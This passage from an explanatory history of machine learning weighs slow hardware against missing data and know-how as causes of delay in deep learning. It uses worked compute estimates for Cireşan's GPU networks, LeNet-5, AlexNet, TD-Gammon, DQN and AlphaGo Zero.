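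Hillis was speaking thirty years later, with the networks of 2016 in mind, so his estimate measures how far the machine was from those networks, not from anything useful. He remembers neural networks as the machine's original purpose, while Hooker includes it among machines designed for logic programming. They agree that the money came from elsewhere. Thinking Machines went bankrupt after funding from DARPA, the American military research agency, ran out.

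Other groups designed chips specifically for neural networks, including an analog chip in 1991 and HiPNeT-1 in 1998. Hooker calls them promising but short-lived. Building a specialised chip meant committing to one algorithm. Hinton gave the Nobel Prize Museum an early chip for Boltzmann machines, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T's Geoffrey Hinton delivers Nobel lecture alongside co-laureate*. He has since said that the original Boltzmann machine was too slow, so researchers who invested in such a chip would have had fast hardware for the wrong method.

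### An old method on a new graphics card

By the 2000s, most researchers thought that plain backpropagation did not work well in networks with many layers. They had good reason, because a sigmoid lets through at most a quarter of the signal, the fraction that passed in step 4 of the example. Nine such layers can reduce the signal to less than a 250,000th of its original size unless large weights make up for the loss. The leading methods for reading digits had therefore become more complicated. Some used convolutional networks, and others first trained each layer separately without labels.

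Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, asked whether deep networks failed or just needed more training time. They trained five plain networks, with two to nine hidden layers, on MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing. A GTX 280 gaming card ran the forward and backward passes 40 times as fast as the computer's CPU. The last column of the table shows roughly how long each run would have taken without the card.

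| Units in the hidden layers | Weights | Test error | Time with the GPU | Time at a fortieth of the speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000, 500 | 1.34 million | 0.49% | 23 hours | 39 days |
| 1500, 1000, 500 | 3.26 million | 0.46% | 44 hours | 74 days |
| 2000, 1500, 1000, 500 | 6.69 million | 0.41% | 67 hours | 111 days |
| 2500, 2000, 1500, 1000, 500 | 12.11 million | 0.35% | 115 hours | 191 days |
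| nine layers of 1000 | 8.86 million | 0.44% | 108 hours | 180 days |

The best network misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, an error rate of 0.35%, compared with previous records of 0.39% and 0.40%. Cireşan and colleagues call the improvement significant, but a gap of four or five digits is small, since a count of 35 would typically vary by about six between test sets by chance alone. The result is stronger evidence that plain backpropagation had caught up with much more complicated methods. A year later, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011) reported an error rate of 0.31% from combining several plain networks.

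All five runs together took 15 days on one card and would have taken about 20 months on the CPU. On the late-1980s workstation, the best network would have taken 46 days to make one pass through the training images, and the number of weight changes that Cireşan and colleagues report implies that it needed more than a thousand passes. A supercomputer would not easily have solved this, because the method changes every weight after each image, so the processors would have spent much of their time waiting for messages from one another.

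This comes close to testing an old method on new hardware. The training rule was ordinary backpropagation, with the weights starting at small random values and the adjustments shrinking as training went on. The network used no convolution, and its layers were not trained separately. The method differed slightly from that of 1986 because the units used a stretched version of the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that LeCun and colleagues had recommended in 1998. Its slope reaches 1.14, compared with a maximum of 0.25 for the sigmoid, so the signal fades much less from layer to layer.

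The program also changed the training images on every pass. It rotated, stretched and sheared them, and added small elastic distortions that imitate an unsteady hand, a technique from 2003. The best network was trained on about 80 million images, almost all different, made from the original 60,000. Cireşan and colleagues say these distortions are why a network with 12 million weights could still read new digits. All five networks were trained with them, so we can't tell from the results how well the networks would have done with the faster card alone.

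The card also needed software. Until 2007, programmers had to express their calculations as graphics operations to run them on a GPU. Cireşan and colleagues used CUDA, a programming language similar to C that NVIDIA released that year.

### Hinton's four causes

Gao's university lecture slides, *A brief history of deep learning*, summarise Hinton's four reasons why backpropagation disappointed people for so long: the labelled data sets were thousands of times too small, the computers were millions of times too slow, researchers chose the starting weights badly, and they used the wrong kind of unit. Faster chips would have directly fixed only the second problem.

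The 2010 experiment suggests that the four items on Hinton's list are less separate than they appear. Its original data set was no larger than before, but the computer made it more than a thousand times larger by distorting the images. The networks started from simple random weights and used a type of unit that was twelve years old, yet they trained well because they could train for so long. On handwritten digits, then, computing power made up for much of what Hinton says was missing. This worked because people know how to distort a 7 so that it remains a 7, but stretching photographs of known dog breeds cannot produce a photograph of a new one.

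Better algorithms can also make up for slower hardware. Better starting weights and better units let a network learn in fewer passes, so researchers who had known about them in 1990 could have trained deeper networks on the machines they had. In any case, Hinton's factor of millions looks too high for digit recognition. Judging by how fast it updated weights, the GTX 280 did about 30 billion useful FLOP per second, about 27,000 times the workstation's measured speed.

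For the first decade after 1986, hardware is still the best single explanation for why there were no large plain networks. A run like the best one of 2010 would have taken lifetimes on a workstation, and no change to the weights or units was likely to make it thousands of times faster. Missing data is a weaker explanation, because postal services and banks had plenty of handwritten digits that someone could have collected before MNIST appeared in 1998.

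The case that backpropagation had to wait for faster hardware is weaker from 1998 on. Cireşan and colleagues report that networks of up to 12 million weights got below 1% error within two hours on the graphics card. The same training would have taken a little over three days on a 2010 CPU and at least two months on a 1998 CPU, which they estimate was 20 or more times slower. As CPUs improved, a patient researcher had a better chance of seeing that big plain networks were promising, but still could not have tested many versions of them. Researchers generally believed that deep networks did not train, so few tried. In the last three years, between the release of CUDA and the record, the hardware and software were both available, but someone still had to write the program.

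## Convolutional networks, from 1980 to 2012

A convolutional network detects small patterns in an image, such as edges and corners, by applying the same weights at every position. Kunihiko Fukushima simulated an early version in Tokyo around 1980, and American banks were using one to read cheques by 1996. In 2012 a far larger one, AlexNet, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and computer vision researchers soon made the method central to their work. Slow hardware delayed photograph recognition much longer than cheque reading, but other obstacles also held back both.

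### One filter at every position

In an ordinary layer, each unit has its own weight for every pixel. If one unit learns to detect an edge in the top left corner, the network still has to learn to detect the same edge in the bottom right. A convolutional layer avoids this repetition by applying a filter, which is a small set of weights, at every position.

Suppose a row of six pixels has the brightnesses 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, and the filter has two weights, −1 and 1. At each position, the computer multiplies the left pixel by −1 and the right pixel by 1, then adds the results. The five positions give 0, 1, 0, 0, −1. The 1 marks where the row gets brighter, and the −1 marks where it gets darker. If the bright patch moves one pixel to the left, both marks move with it.

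An ordinary layer with six inputs and five outputs has 30 weights and does 30 multiplications. The filter has 2 weights but uses them at five positions, so it does 10 multiplications. It has a fifteenth as many weights but still does a third of the multiplications. The arithmetic falls because each output depends on two pixels instead of six, not because the weights are reused.

The difference is much larger in real networks. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) describes LeNet-5, a network for reading handwritten characters. Its first layer applies six filters of 5 by 5 pixels to an image of 32 by 32. Each filter has 25 weights and an adjustable constant, so the layer has 156 adjustable numbers. Each filter is applied at 28 × 28 = 784 positions, so the layer has 4,704 units and 4,704 × 26 = 122,304 connections. An ordinary layer with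 as many units would need 4.8 million weights. Convolution therefore reduces the number of weights about 31,000-fold and the arithmetic about 39-fold.

A network with fewer weights needs less memory and fewer training examples. Its training compute depends on the number of connections, however, so the rule of 6 FLOP per weight per example becomes 6 FLOP per connection per example. The arithmetic grows with the area of the image. On an image of 64 by 64 pixels, the same 156 numbers would require 4.6 times as much arithmetic. Researchers could therefore train on small pictures of digits long before they had enough compute to train on photographs.

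### The neocognitron

*Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) describes a network meant to model how the brain recognises shapes. Fukushima, who worked at the research laboratories of the Japanese broadcaster NHK, based the design on David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's theory of the visual system. The network's layers alternate between detecting features and making the detection less sensitive to position. Detectors for the same feature share their weights. A cell in the next layer responds if any of several neighbouring detectors does, so it still responds when the image shifts slightly.

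The neocognitron learned without labels. Whenever Fukushima showed it a pattern, the detectors that responded most strongly in their area strengthened the connections that had activated them, and the network copied each change to all the other detectors for the same feature. He showed it the digits 0 to 4, twenty times each. Afterwards a different output cell responded to each digit, even when he moved or distorted the digit or added some noise.

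The network could learn all ten digits only if Fukushima carefully chose the settings and the order in which he presented the digits. He thought 24 groups of detectors per layer were too few, but he had not tried more "because of the lack of memory capacity of our computer".

This is direct testimony that hardware limited an experiment, but more memory might not have helped much. The dimensions Fukushima gives imply that the neocognitron had about 29,000 different adjustable weights and 1.2 million connections. Nine years later, a network with a third as many weights and a twentieth as many connections read all ten digits in the handwriting of many people. It learned from thousands of labelled examples through backpropagation, which can adjust all the layers together towards the right answers.

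### Zip codes in 1989

LeCun, Boser and colleagues built that later network at AT&T Bell Laboratories and described it in *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989). They took 9,298 digits from envelopes that had passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York, and shrank them to 16 by 16 pixels. They trained the network on 7,291 of the digits and tested it on the other 2,007.

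The network had two convolutional layers, a layer of 30 ordinary units and ten outputs, with 64,660 connections and 9,760 weights in all. Training took 23 passes through the data and three days on a Sun-4/260, the late-1980s workstation used in the earlier calculations. The finished network misread 0.14% of the training digits and 5.0% of the test digits. Two people who tried the test digits misread 2.5% of them on average.

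At 6 FLOP per connection, the run took about 65 billion FLOP. Over three days, that averages 250,000 FLOP/s, about a quarter of the speed that Dongarra measured on the same model of computer. Part of the gap is probably because the training method also estimated how the slope of the error was changing, and the figure of 6 FLOP per connection does not include that work.

Slow hardware affected the design too. The group left out separate layers for averaging neighbouring outputs because they thought these would need too much computation. They soon included such layers in a second network, described in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (1989). It had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 weights, and also trained for about three days, on a newer Sun workstation. Its error was 3.4% on a test set that included 700 printed digits. All its mistakes were on handwriting,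 so it must have misread about 4.6% of the handwritten digits.

Running the trained network took little computation. A signal-processing chip on a board in an ordinary PC could read 10 to 12 digits a second from a video camera, and most of that time went into scaling the digits to the right size.

A well-equipped laboratory could probably have trained the first of these networks in 1980. On a computer that did a million instructions per second, at ten instructions per FLOP, the 65 billion FLOP of training would have taken about a week, or a month if the program ran as inefficiently as the one in 1989. Developing the method at that speed would have been painful, but hardware does not explain why nobody trained a convolutional network with backpropagation in the early 1980s, when neural network researchers were only just rediscovering backpropagation.

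### The 1989 network on a 2022 laptop

In 2022 Karpathy, who had led computer vision at Tesla, rebuilt the zip-code network from the paper's description. The CPU in his MacBook Air trained it in about 90 seconds, roughly 3,000 times as fast as the original Sun workstation. An A100, one of the fastest data-centre GPUs of the time, was slower than the laptop because the network is so small, and processes so little data before each weight update, that most of the GPU sits idle. Karpathy estimated that processing all the training images together could make the run another 100 times faster.

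With the original methods, his network misclassified 82 of 2,007 test digits, or 4.1%. He then applied modern techniques one after another, keeping the network about the same size. Each row of the table includes the changes in the rows above it.

| Training method | Passes through the data | Mistakes on 2,007 test digits |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe of 1989 | 23 | 82 |
| An error measure designed for choosing between categories | 23 | 87 |
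| AdamW, which adapts the size of the adjustment to each weight | 23 | 72 |
| Random shifts of the training images by up to one pixel | 60 | 43 |
| Dropout and rectified units | 80 | 32 |

The final recipe makes about 60% fewer mistakes than the original. Karpathy estimated that training with it in 1989 would have taken almost twelve days instead of three. A group at Bell Labs could have managed that, so the hardware was fast enough to get the better result with a network of this size, but the group lacked the know-how.

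More data helped less on its own. Trained on 50,000 digits instead of 7,291, the network made 54 mistakes on the test digits with the 1989 recipe, and 24 with the modern techniques added. Karpathy concluded that a larger data set would have been an effective improvement in 1989. But he trained on the 50,000 digits for 100 passes, about 30 times as many examples as in the original run, which would have taken three months at the Sun's speed. Using more data therefore required more computing time as well as more labelled digits.

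The rerun also shows that a faster computer does little by itself. The same network with the same recipe reaches about the same error 3,000 times sooner. The speed becomes useful when someone uses it to look for a better recipe. The five versions in the table would have taken the Sun about a month, not counting Karpathy's failed attempts. He also drew on decades of other people's experiments when choosing what to try. After these changes he ran out of easy improvements, and he thought a time traveller in 1989 would eventually have needed a bigger computer to go further.

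The comparison isn't exact, because the original digits have apparently been lost. Karpathy used shrunken digits from MNIST instead, and these may be easier to read. His best network misread 1.25% of them, half the rate at which people misread the originals. He also checked every change on the same test digits, so he may have favoured changes that happened to suit them. Neither problem seems large enough to explain a fall from 82 mistakes to 32, since he tested all the versions in the table on the same digits.

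### LeNet-5 and the cheque readers

By 1998 the Bell Labs group had trained a larger network, LeNet-5, on more data. It had 60,000 weights and 345,308 connections, and its training set was the 60,000 digits of MNIST. Twenty passes through the data took two to three days on one 200 MHz processor. The error rate was 0.95%, or 0.8% when LeCun and colleagues added randomly distorted copies of the training digits. In their tests, ordinary networks with one hidden layer had error rates of at least 3.6% unless they first straightened the slanted digits. The plain network that set the 2010 record had no convolution, but it needed 12 million weights and more than a thousand passes.

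The group did not consider anything like LeNet-5 in 1989 because, they write, it would have needed "several weeks' training and more data than were available". Their estimate of the training time is consistent with the arithmetic: LeNet-5 required about 2.5 trillion FLOP, which would have taken six weeks at the speed of their second 1989 network. This is good evidence that slow hardware stopped people from trying an idea they already had, and that they also lacked the data for it.

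Banks used LeNet-5 as one part of a system for reading cheques. Other parts located the amount, proposed several ways to cut it into separate characters and chose the most plausible reading of the whole amount. NCR, a maker of banking equipment, began installing such systems in 1996. The 1998 paper puts the volume at several million cheques a day in its abstract but at millions a month in its introduction. The journalist Cade Metz, quoted in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, wrote that the technology at one point read more than 10% of all cheques deposited in the United States.

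For this task, convolutional networks went from a first demonstration to commercial use in about seven years, on ordinary processors. That is hard to reconcile with Hooker's statement that networks with multiple layers couldn't be trained on CPUs. LeNet-5 had seven layers and was trained on a single CPU over a long weekend. Her point is stronger for large images, where the arithmetic quickly becomes too much for a CPU.

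Even on digits, convolutional networks had no decisive lead. Support vector machines, which separate categories with the widest possible boundary, reached an error of 0.8% to 1.4% without built-in knowledge that the inputs were pictures. The basic support vector machine needed about 14 million multiplications to read one digit, compared with about 400,000 for LeNet-5, but researchers mostly compared methods by error rate. LeCun and colleagues predicted that the advantage of neural networks would grow as data sets did, but they had no data set large enough to prove it, and many researchers moved to support vector machines.

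### Convolution on graphics cards

Kumar Chellapilla, Sidd Puri and Patrice Simard ran a convolutional network on a GPU in 2006, four times as fast as on a CPU. In 2011 Dan Cireşan and colleagues at IDSIA, a Swiss research institute, reported a 60-fold speedup. Their networks won four image-recognition competitions between May 2011 and September 2012. By then, a programmer could train such a network on a gaming card, but needed detailed knowledge of how the chip worked because no general software for training neural networks on GPUs existed.

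Few people seemed interested in the new machines. Understanding AI reports that downloads of CUDA peaked in 2009 and then fell for three years. In 2009 Hinton's group used CUDA to train a network to recognise speech. Hinton told a conference of about a thousand researchers that they should buy NVIDIA cards. He then asked NVIDIA for a free card but did not get one.

Anyone rich enough could also do large runs without GPUs. Google trained its cat-recognition network of 2012 on 16,000 CPU cores. A year later, a team did the same task with GPUs. It may have used several machines with four GPUs each, rather than the four in total that Hooker counts, but this was still equipment that a university department could buy, and it replaced a company's data centre. The computing power for a big network therefore existed before most researchers could afford it. GPUs made that power available to many more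 people, who could then use it repeatedly.

### ImageNet

The data for large networks came from Fei-Fei Li, who was hardly thinking about neural networks. She had built a set of 9,000 labelled pictures in 101 categories for her doctorate, and had seen that recognition programs improved with more varied data. At Princeton in 2007, she began collecting pictures of every kind of object she could list, starting from WordNet, a database of English words. One mentor told her she had taken the idea "way too far".

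Image search engines could supply candidate pictures, but people had to check them. Li and her student Jia Deng calculated that even with an efficient system, Princeton undergraduates would need more than 18 years to do this. They turned to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people around the world do small tasks for pay, and finished in two years. The result, ImageNet, had 14 million images in nearly 22,000 categories, and three people had looked at each image. Li presented it in 2009 and started an annual contest in 2010 with a smaller version of about 1.4 million images in 1,000 categories.

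Nobody could easily have built ImageNet in 1998, even with unlimited computing power for training. The web held far fewer photographs, and Mechanical Turk did not exist. The images also needed reliable labels. In 2008 another group released almost 80 million tiny pictures gathered automatically from the web, but the labels were too unreliable for ordinary training. Researchers had to relabel a subset of 60,000 pictures, called CIFAR-10, before training on it.

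At first, data alone did little to improve results. Support vector machines won the ImageNet contests of 2010 and 2011, and the 2011 winner was barely better than the 2010 one. In her memoir, quoted in Understanding AI, Li recalls wondering whether ImageNet was too much for most algorithms.

### AlexNet

The third contest had a very different result. Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, two of Hinton's students in Toronto, entered a convolutional network with eight layers, 650,000 units and 60 million weights. It resembled LeNet-5, except that it was larger and used dropout and rectified units. Krizhevsky had already written a program to train small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, and Sutskever persuaded him to try ImageNet.

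The network went through its 1.2 million training images 90 times. It was too large for the memory of one graphics card, so Krizhevsky split it across two GTX 580 gaming cards, which cost about $500 each. Training took five to six days in his bedroom at his parents' house. The contest counted an answer as wrong if the right category was not among a program's five best guesses. The team's entry had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with about 26% for the runner-up.

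The 15.3% error rate came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on 15 million ImageNet pictures. The winning entry therefore took considerably more computing than the single run people usually cite.

In that single run, each image took about 1.43 billion FLOP for the forward pass, and three times that for the forward and backward passes together. With 1.2 million images and 90 passes through the dataset, the total is 4.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, very close to Epoch AI's 4.7 × 10¹⁷. Counting 6 FLOP per weight, for 60 million weights, instead of 6 per connection would give less than a tenth of that. The two cards together ran at about a trillion FLOP per second, roughly 30% of their peak.

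Training AlexNet took about 7 million times as much compute as training the zip-code network of 1989. AlexNet did about 11,000 times as much arithmetic per image and processed about 640 times as many images. Most of the growth therefore came from larger pictures and a larger network, which became worthwhile only with enough labelled images to fit all the weights.

### Could someone have trained AlexNet in 1998?

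Suppose a researcher in 1998 had AlexNet's design, its code and all of ImageNet. The table shows how long one training run of 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP would have taken at several speeds.

| Machine | Speed, FLOP/s | Time for one run |
|---|---|---|
| 200 MHz processor, at the speed it trained LeNet-5 | 10 to 14 million | 1,000 to 1,600 years |
| 333 MHz PC, at its measured speed on linear equations | 69 million | 216 years |
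| 333 MHz PC, at peak speed | 333 million | 45 years |
| ASCI Red, at a tenth of its peak | 183 billion | 30 days |
| ASCI Red, at peak speed | 1.83 trillion | 3 days |
| Two GTX 580 cards in 2012, in practice | about 1 trillion | 5 to 6 days |

Even at peak speed, a single PC would have taken longer than a researcher's career to finish the run, and more realistic estimates are in centuries. About 2,600 such PCs could have finished it in a month if splitting the work among them caused no loss of efficiency.

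ASCI Red, the fastest supercomputer of 1997, could have trained AlexNet in days or weeks. The estimate that assumes a tenth of its peak speed is more plausible than the one that assumes full speed, because AlexNet changes its weights after every 128 images. If each processor handled whole images, at most 128 of the machine's 9,152 processors would have had any work. To use more of them, programmers would have had to split the calculations for each image among processors, or change the weights less often and test whether the network still learned. They could probably have solved this, but it would have taken a lot of time on a machine that the government wanted for other work.

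Developing such a network also takes many runs. Krizhevsky spent much of 2012 adjusting the settings, and two graphics cards running all year could have completed about 65 full runs. Those 65 runs would have occupied all of ASCI Red for more than six months at peak speed, or for over five years at a tenth of that speed. In 2012 the equipment cost about $1,000, and nobody had to ask permission to use it. Judged by computing power alone, a single demonstration was possible about fifteen years before a student could train such a network repeatedly.

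The gap was smaller for a well-funded laboratory in the late 2000s. If each card was 60 times as fast as a CPU, as Cireşan and colleagues found for their own network, two CPUs would have needed eleven months for one run. A company with a few hundred CPUs could have finished in days if its programmers found an efficient way to divide the work.

### Hardware, data and know-how

How much of the wait was due to hardware depends on the task. The first digit-reading network trained in three days on a workstation, and banks were using its successor within seven years. Faster machines allowed larger and more accurate versions, but much of the improvement Karpathy found would have been possible on the original computer. The group in 1989 mainly lacked better training methods, though slow experiments made those methods harder for anyone to find.

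Until the late 2000s, researchers who wanted to train networks on photographs lacked both the hardware and the data. With two GTX 580 cards in 1998, LeCun could have trained a network of AlexNet's size, but he would not have had a million labelled photographs to train it on. If Li had finished ImageNet then, most researchers would have needed centuries of computer time to use all of it. We can't divide the delay between the two causes, just as Fichte and colleagues could not divide the gains in their experiment between new programs and new computers. Fixing only one shortage would have produced a network between LeNet-5 and AlexNet, such as one trained on smaller pictures or fewer categories.

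Slow hardware delayed the data as well as the training, because Li's project depended on digital photographs and websites that cheap computing had produced. Karpathy gives most of the credit for AlexNet to the engineers who made chips faster and hard drives bigger, and to those who built image search, Mechanical Turk and CUDA. Faster chips alone would not have created the photographs or a worldwide workforce to label them.

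In the last few years before 2012, the remaining obstacles were a difficult piece of programming and the widespread belief that neural networks were a dead end. The hardware and data were already there. CUDA had been available since 2007 and ImageNet since 2009, and researchers were already training convolutional networks on gaming cards. Yet none of the eleven teams that entered the first ImageNet contest in 2010 used a deep neural network. Hinton's team submitted the first one in 2012.

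## Reinforcement learning, from checkers programs to language models

Networks that read digits or recognise photographs learn from examples that people have labelled with the right answers. In reinforcement learning, a program acts and then receives a reward, a number that measures how well it did. The reward often comes long after the actions that earned it. A backgammon player makes dozens of moves before the game ends, and the final score doesn't show which moves were good.

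By 1992, researchers had published the main methods of reinforcement learning, and the program TD-Gammon was using one of them to play backgammon against world-class opponents. It needed only the ordinary computers of the time. Attempts to repeat this success on other problems had mostly disappointing results, and the next result to attract as much attention, on Atari video games, came two decades later. Anyone who argues that reinforcement learning had to wait for faster hardware needs to explain why it worked for backgammon without it.

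### Three ways to learn from reward

Rich Sutton published temporal-difference learning in 1988. The program keeps estimating how the game will end, and after each move it shifts its earlier estimates towards the latest one, which is usually better informed. The change to each weight is

α × (new estimate − old estimate) × (slope + λ × previous slope + λ² × the slope before that + …).

The slope is how fast the estimate for a position changes as the weight increases. α is a small number that sets the size of the adjustment. λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the program corrects its older estimates.

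Suppose a program estimates a player's chance of winning by multiplying the number of strong points the player holds by a single weight, 0.2. With two strong points, the estimate is 0.4. A move later the player has three, and the estimate is 0.6. The slope of the estimate with respect to the weight is 2 at the first position, so with α = 0.05 the weight rises by 0.05 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.02, to 0.22. This raises the estimate for the first position to 0.44 before anyone has won. If the player wins on the next move, the program uses the result, 1, in place of a new estimate. The estimate for the second position is now 3 × 0.22 = 0.66, which is 0.34 too low. With λ = 0.5, the earlier slope counts half, so the slopes add up to 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4, and the weight rises by 0.05 × 0.34 × 4 = 0.068. In a real network, backpropagation computes the slopes.

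Q-learning, from Chris Watkins's 1989 doctoral thesis, estimates the value of each possible action instead of each position. After an action, the target for its value is the reward plus the value of the best next action, which is discounted slightly because it lies in the future. If an action earns a reward of 1, the best next action is worth 5 and the discount factor is 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. An old estimate of 4 then moves part of the way towards 5.5. The program can learn this way from any recorded action, including one it would no longer choose.

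Policy gradient methods directly adjust the probability of each action. Ronald Williams, who had co-written the 1986 *Nature* paper on backpropagation, published the basic version in 1992. The program picks actions at random according to its current probabilities. It raises the probability of actions that earned more than the average reward and lowers the probability of those that earned less. If one attempt earns 1 and another earns 0, the average is 0.5, so the program learns from both.

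### The cost of experience

A reinforcement learner has to produce its own training data, and this often takes most of the computing. To choose a move, TD-Gammon scored every position it could legally reach, about 20 on average. Scoring each position took 2 FLOP per weight, so choosing a move took about 40 FLOP per weight, compared with roughly 6 for learning from it.

A fast simulator can therefore matter as much as a fast learner. Gerald Tesauro of IBM, who wrote TD-Gammon, explains in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995) that a program can play any number of games without a physical board, while a program learning to trade has only a limited record of past prices. A robot that needs a minute per attempt can make only about 525,000 attempts a year, however fast its computer is. At that rate, the 1.5 million games used to train the article's strongest version of TD-Gammon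 would have taken nearly three years.

### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel, also at IBM, wrote a checkers program in the 1950s that learned from its own games. It looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions with a weighted sum of features. One copy adjusted its weights after every move while it played against a copy with fixed weights. If the first copy won, its weights replaced the second's.

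In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) reported that a program could learn to play better than its author in 8 to 10 hours of machine time. His computer, an IBM 704, could do at most 12,000 floating-point additions a second, or about 430 million in ten hours. Samuel wrote that good amateurs found the program "tricky but beatable".

In 1962 Samuel's checkers program won a game against a player named Robert Nealey. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* says the win created the false impression that checkers was solved, so researchers moved on to chess and largely ignored checkers for more than 25 years. Samuel's follow-up paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, reported a much stronger program that still could not outplay masters. If few people were working on checkers, slow hardware can't be the whole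 reason for the long gap.

### TD-Gammon

TD-Gammon was a small neural network that learned by playing against itself. It started with random weights, so its first games were nonsense and could last thousands of moves. After a few thousand games it had learned basic tactics, such as hitting exposed pieces. After 200,000 games, a version with 40 hidden units that saw only the raw board reached a strong intermediate level, matching Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games and won the 1989 Computer Olympiad.

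Tesauro then added Neurogammon's hand-designed features to the inputs, and TD-Gammon became stronger than every earlier backgammon program. The table shows its results against leading human players.

| Version | Training games | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, late 1991 | 300,000 | Bill Robertie, Paul Magriel, Malcolm Davis | lost 13 points in 51 games |
| 2.0, 1992 | 800,000 | several top players | lost 7 points in 38 games |
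| 2.1 | 1,500,000 | Bill Robertie | lost 1 point in 40 games |

Luck can strongly affect the results of a few dozen games, but experts who studied TD-Gammon's moves were also impressed. Kit Woolsey, then ranked third in the world, wrote that its positional judgement was far better than his own. TD-Gammon also played some opening rolls differently from the way experts had favoured for 30 years, and tournament players soon adopted its moves.

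The version that saw only the raw board had about 200 inputs and 8,000 weights. Assuming 55 moves per game, 200,000 games contain 11 million moves. At about 46 FLOP per weight for each move, training took roughly 4 trillion FLOP, a little more than LeNet-5 needed, or six weeks on the late-1980s workstation. Temporal-difference learning therefore had to wait only three or four years for its first major success, and researchers already had the hardware.

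### Why backgammon was different

Tesauro thought the dice helped in several ways. They forced the program into positions it would not have chosen, so it explored more of the game. In chess or Go, a program that plays itself can settle into a narrow set of positions and learn a strategy that only works there. The dice also helped random games finish, so the program always got a reward. Because luck always plays a part, a small change in a backgammon position usually changes the chance of winning only slightly, whereas in chess, moving one pawn can turn a win into a loss.

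Simple rules also work well in backgammon. Early in training, the network learned rules such as "exposed pieces are bad", which a plain weighted sum of the inputs can express. Those rules alone made it better than a typical human beginner, and it could build on them. Tesauro expected such rules to work less well in chess and Go, where the value of a piece depends more on the pieces around it.

In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, Pollack and Blair (1998) tested how much of TD-Gammon's success was due to its learning method. They trained a network with 3,980 weights without backpropagation or temporal differences. A champion network played a few games against a copy with small random changes, and if the copy won, the champion's weights moved 5% of the way towards it. After 100,000 rounds, the champion won 40% of its games against PUBEVAL, a moderately good program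 that Tesauro had trained. Pollack and Blair concluded that backgammon itself and learning through self-play deserved much of the credit. Their player was far weaker than TD-Gammon, though, so the experiment does more to explain why learning got started than how it reached near-championship play.

Q-learning with a neural network could also diverge, meaning that its estimates got worse and worse instead of settling down. Most researchers therefore moved to weighted sums of hand-designed features, which had better guarantees of convergence. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) adds that the failures in chess, Go and checkers led to a widespread belief that TD-Gammon was a special case.

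None of these explanations is directly about slow computers, but they don't rule out hardware as a cause. A larger network and more search might have overcome the difficulties of chess and Go, and the later successes on Atari games and Go let us estimate how much more computing that would have taken.

### Atari games

Twenty years after TD-Gammon, Mnih and colleagues at the London company DeepMind wondered what the hardware improvements since then might add. Their program, DQN, learned to play Atari 2600 games from the pixels on the screen. A convolutional network took the last four frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, and estimated the value of every joystick action. They used the same design and settings for seven games.

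Each version trained on 10 million frames of one game. DQN beat all earlier learning programs on six of the seven games and a human expert on three. In 2015 DeepMind published a larger study in *Nature* that used 49 games and 50 million frames per game, or about 38 days of play. DQN beat the best earlier learning programs on 43 of the games and scored more than three-quarters as much as a professional games tester on 29.

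Much of DQN dated from around 1990. Q-learning and convolutional networks trained with backpropagation were from 1989. In the early 1990s, Long-Ji Lin developed experience replay and combined it with Q-learning and a simple neural network. In experience replay, the program stores its experiences and learns from random samples of them, so it can use each one several times and avoid learning only from a run of nearly identical frames. Lin's network received a short description of the situation, while DQN had to learn its own features from pixels. DQN's rectified units and its method for adapting the size of weight adjustments were newer. In 2015, DeepMind also began calculating the training targets with an older copy of the network, which kept them from shifting after every update.

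We can estimate how much computing DQN needed from its design. The network has about 3 million connections, so choosing an action takes 6 million FLOP. At each step it also learns from 32 stored experiences. Each needs 6 FLOP per connection for learning and another 2 for calculating the target, which comes to about 760 million FLOP per step. Unlike TD-Gammon, DQN therefore used most of its computing for learning. Running the Atari emulator took even less computing than choosing an action.

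DQN took about 2.5 million steps if the 10 million frames include those it skipped between actions, and 10 million steps if they don't. Its total compute was therefore between 2 × 10¹⁵ and 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, at most a sixtieth of AlexNet's. A 1998 PC at its measured speed would have needed between 10 months and three and a half years to train on a single game. The replay memory would not have fit either, because a million shrunken frames take up about 7 gigabytes, more than 50 times the memory of a good PC of the time. A 2010 CPU, about 20 times as fast, would have finished the same run in two to nine weeks.

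So slow hardware probably delayed DQN in the 1990s, especially since its designers needed many runs to make it stable. By the late 2000s, a patient group with a few dozen computers could have developed it.

*State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Machado and colleagues, 2015) gives another reason to doubt that hardware was the only obstacle. Liang and colleagues identified the properties that made DQN's network successful and built them into a simple weighted sum of features, which was competitive with DQN and practical to compute. Scores at that level therefore did not require a deep network, although the team knew which features to design only because they had studied DQN.

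Some Atari games remained difficult. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts that in 2020 a program succeeded in 57 games by using a controller to manage how it learned in each one. That program, DeepMind's Agent57, needed nearly 80 billion frames, or about 42 years of play. In 2022 another DeepMind program beat the human benchmark on the same 57 games with 390 million frames, about 200 times fewer. Hardware would have needed many years of improvement to match this gain from better algorithms.

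### Go

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2017, learned Go entirely by playing against itself. Before each move, its network guided a search through about 1,600 possible continuations. The network then learned to predict the move the search selected and the eventual winner. A stronger network made the search better, which gave the network better moves to learn from. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games of a match against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

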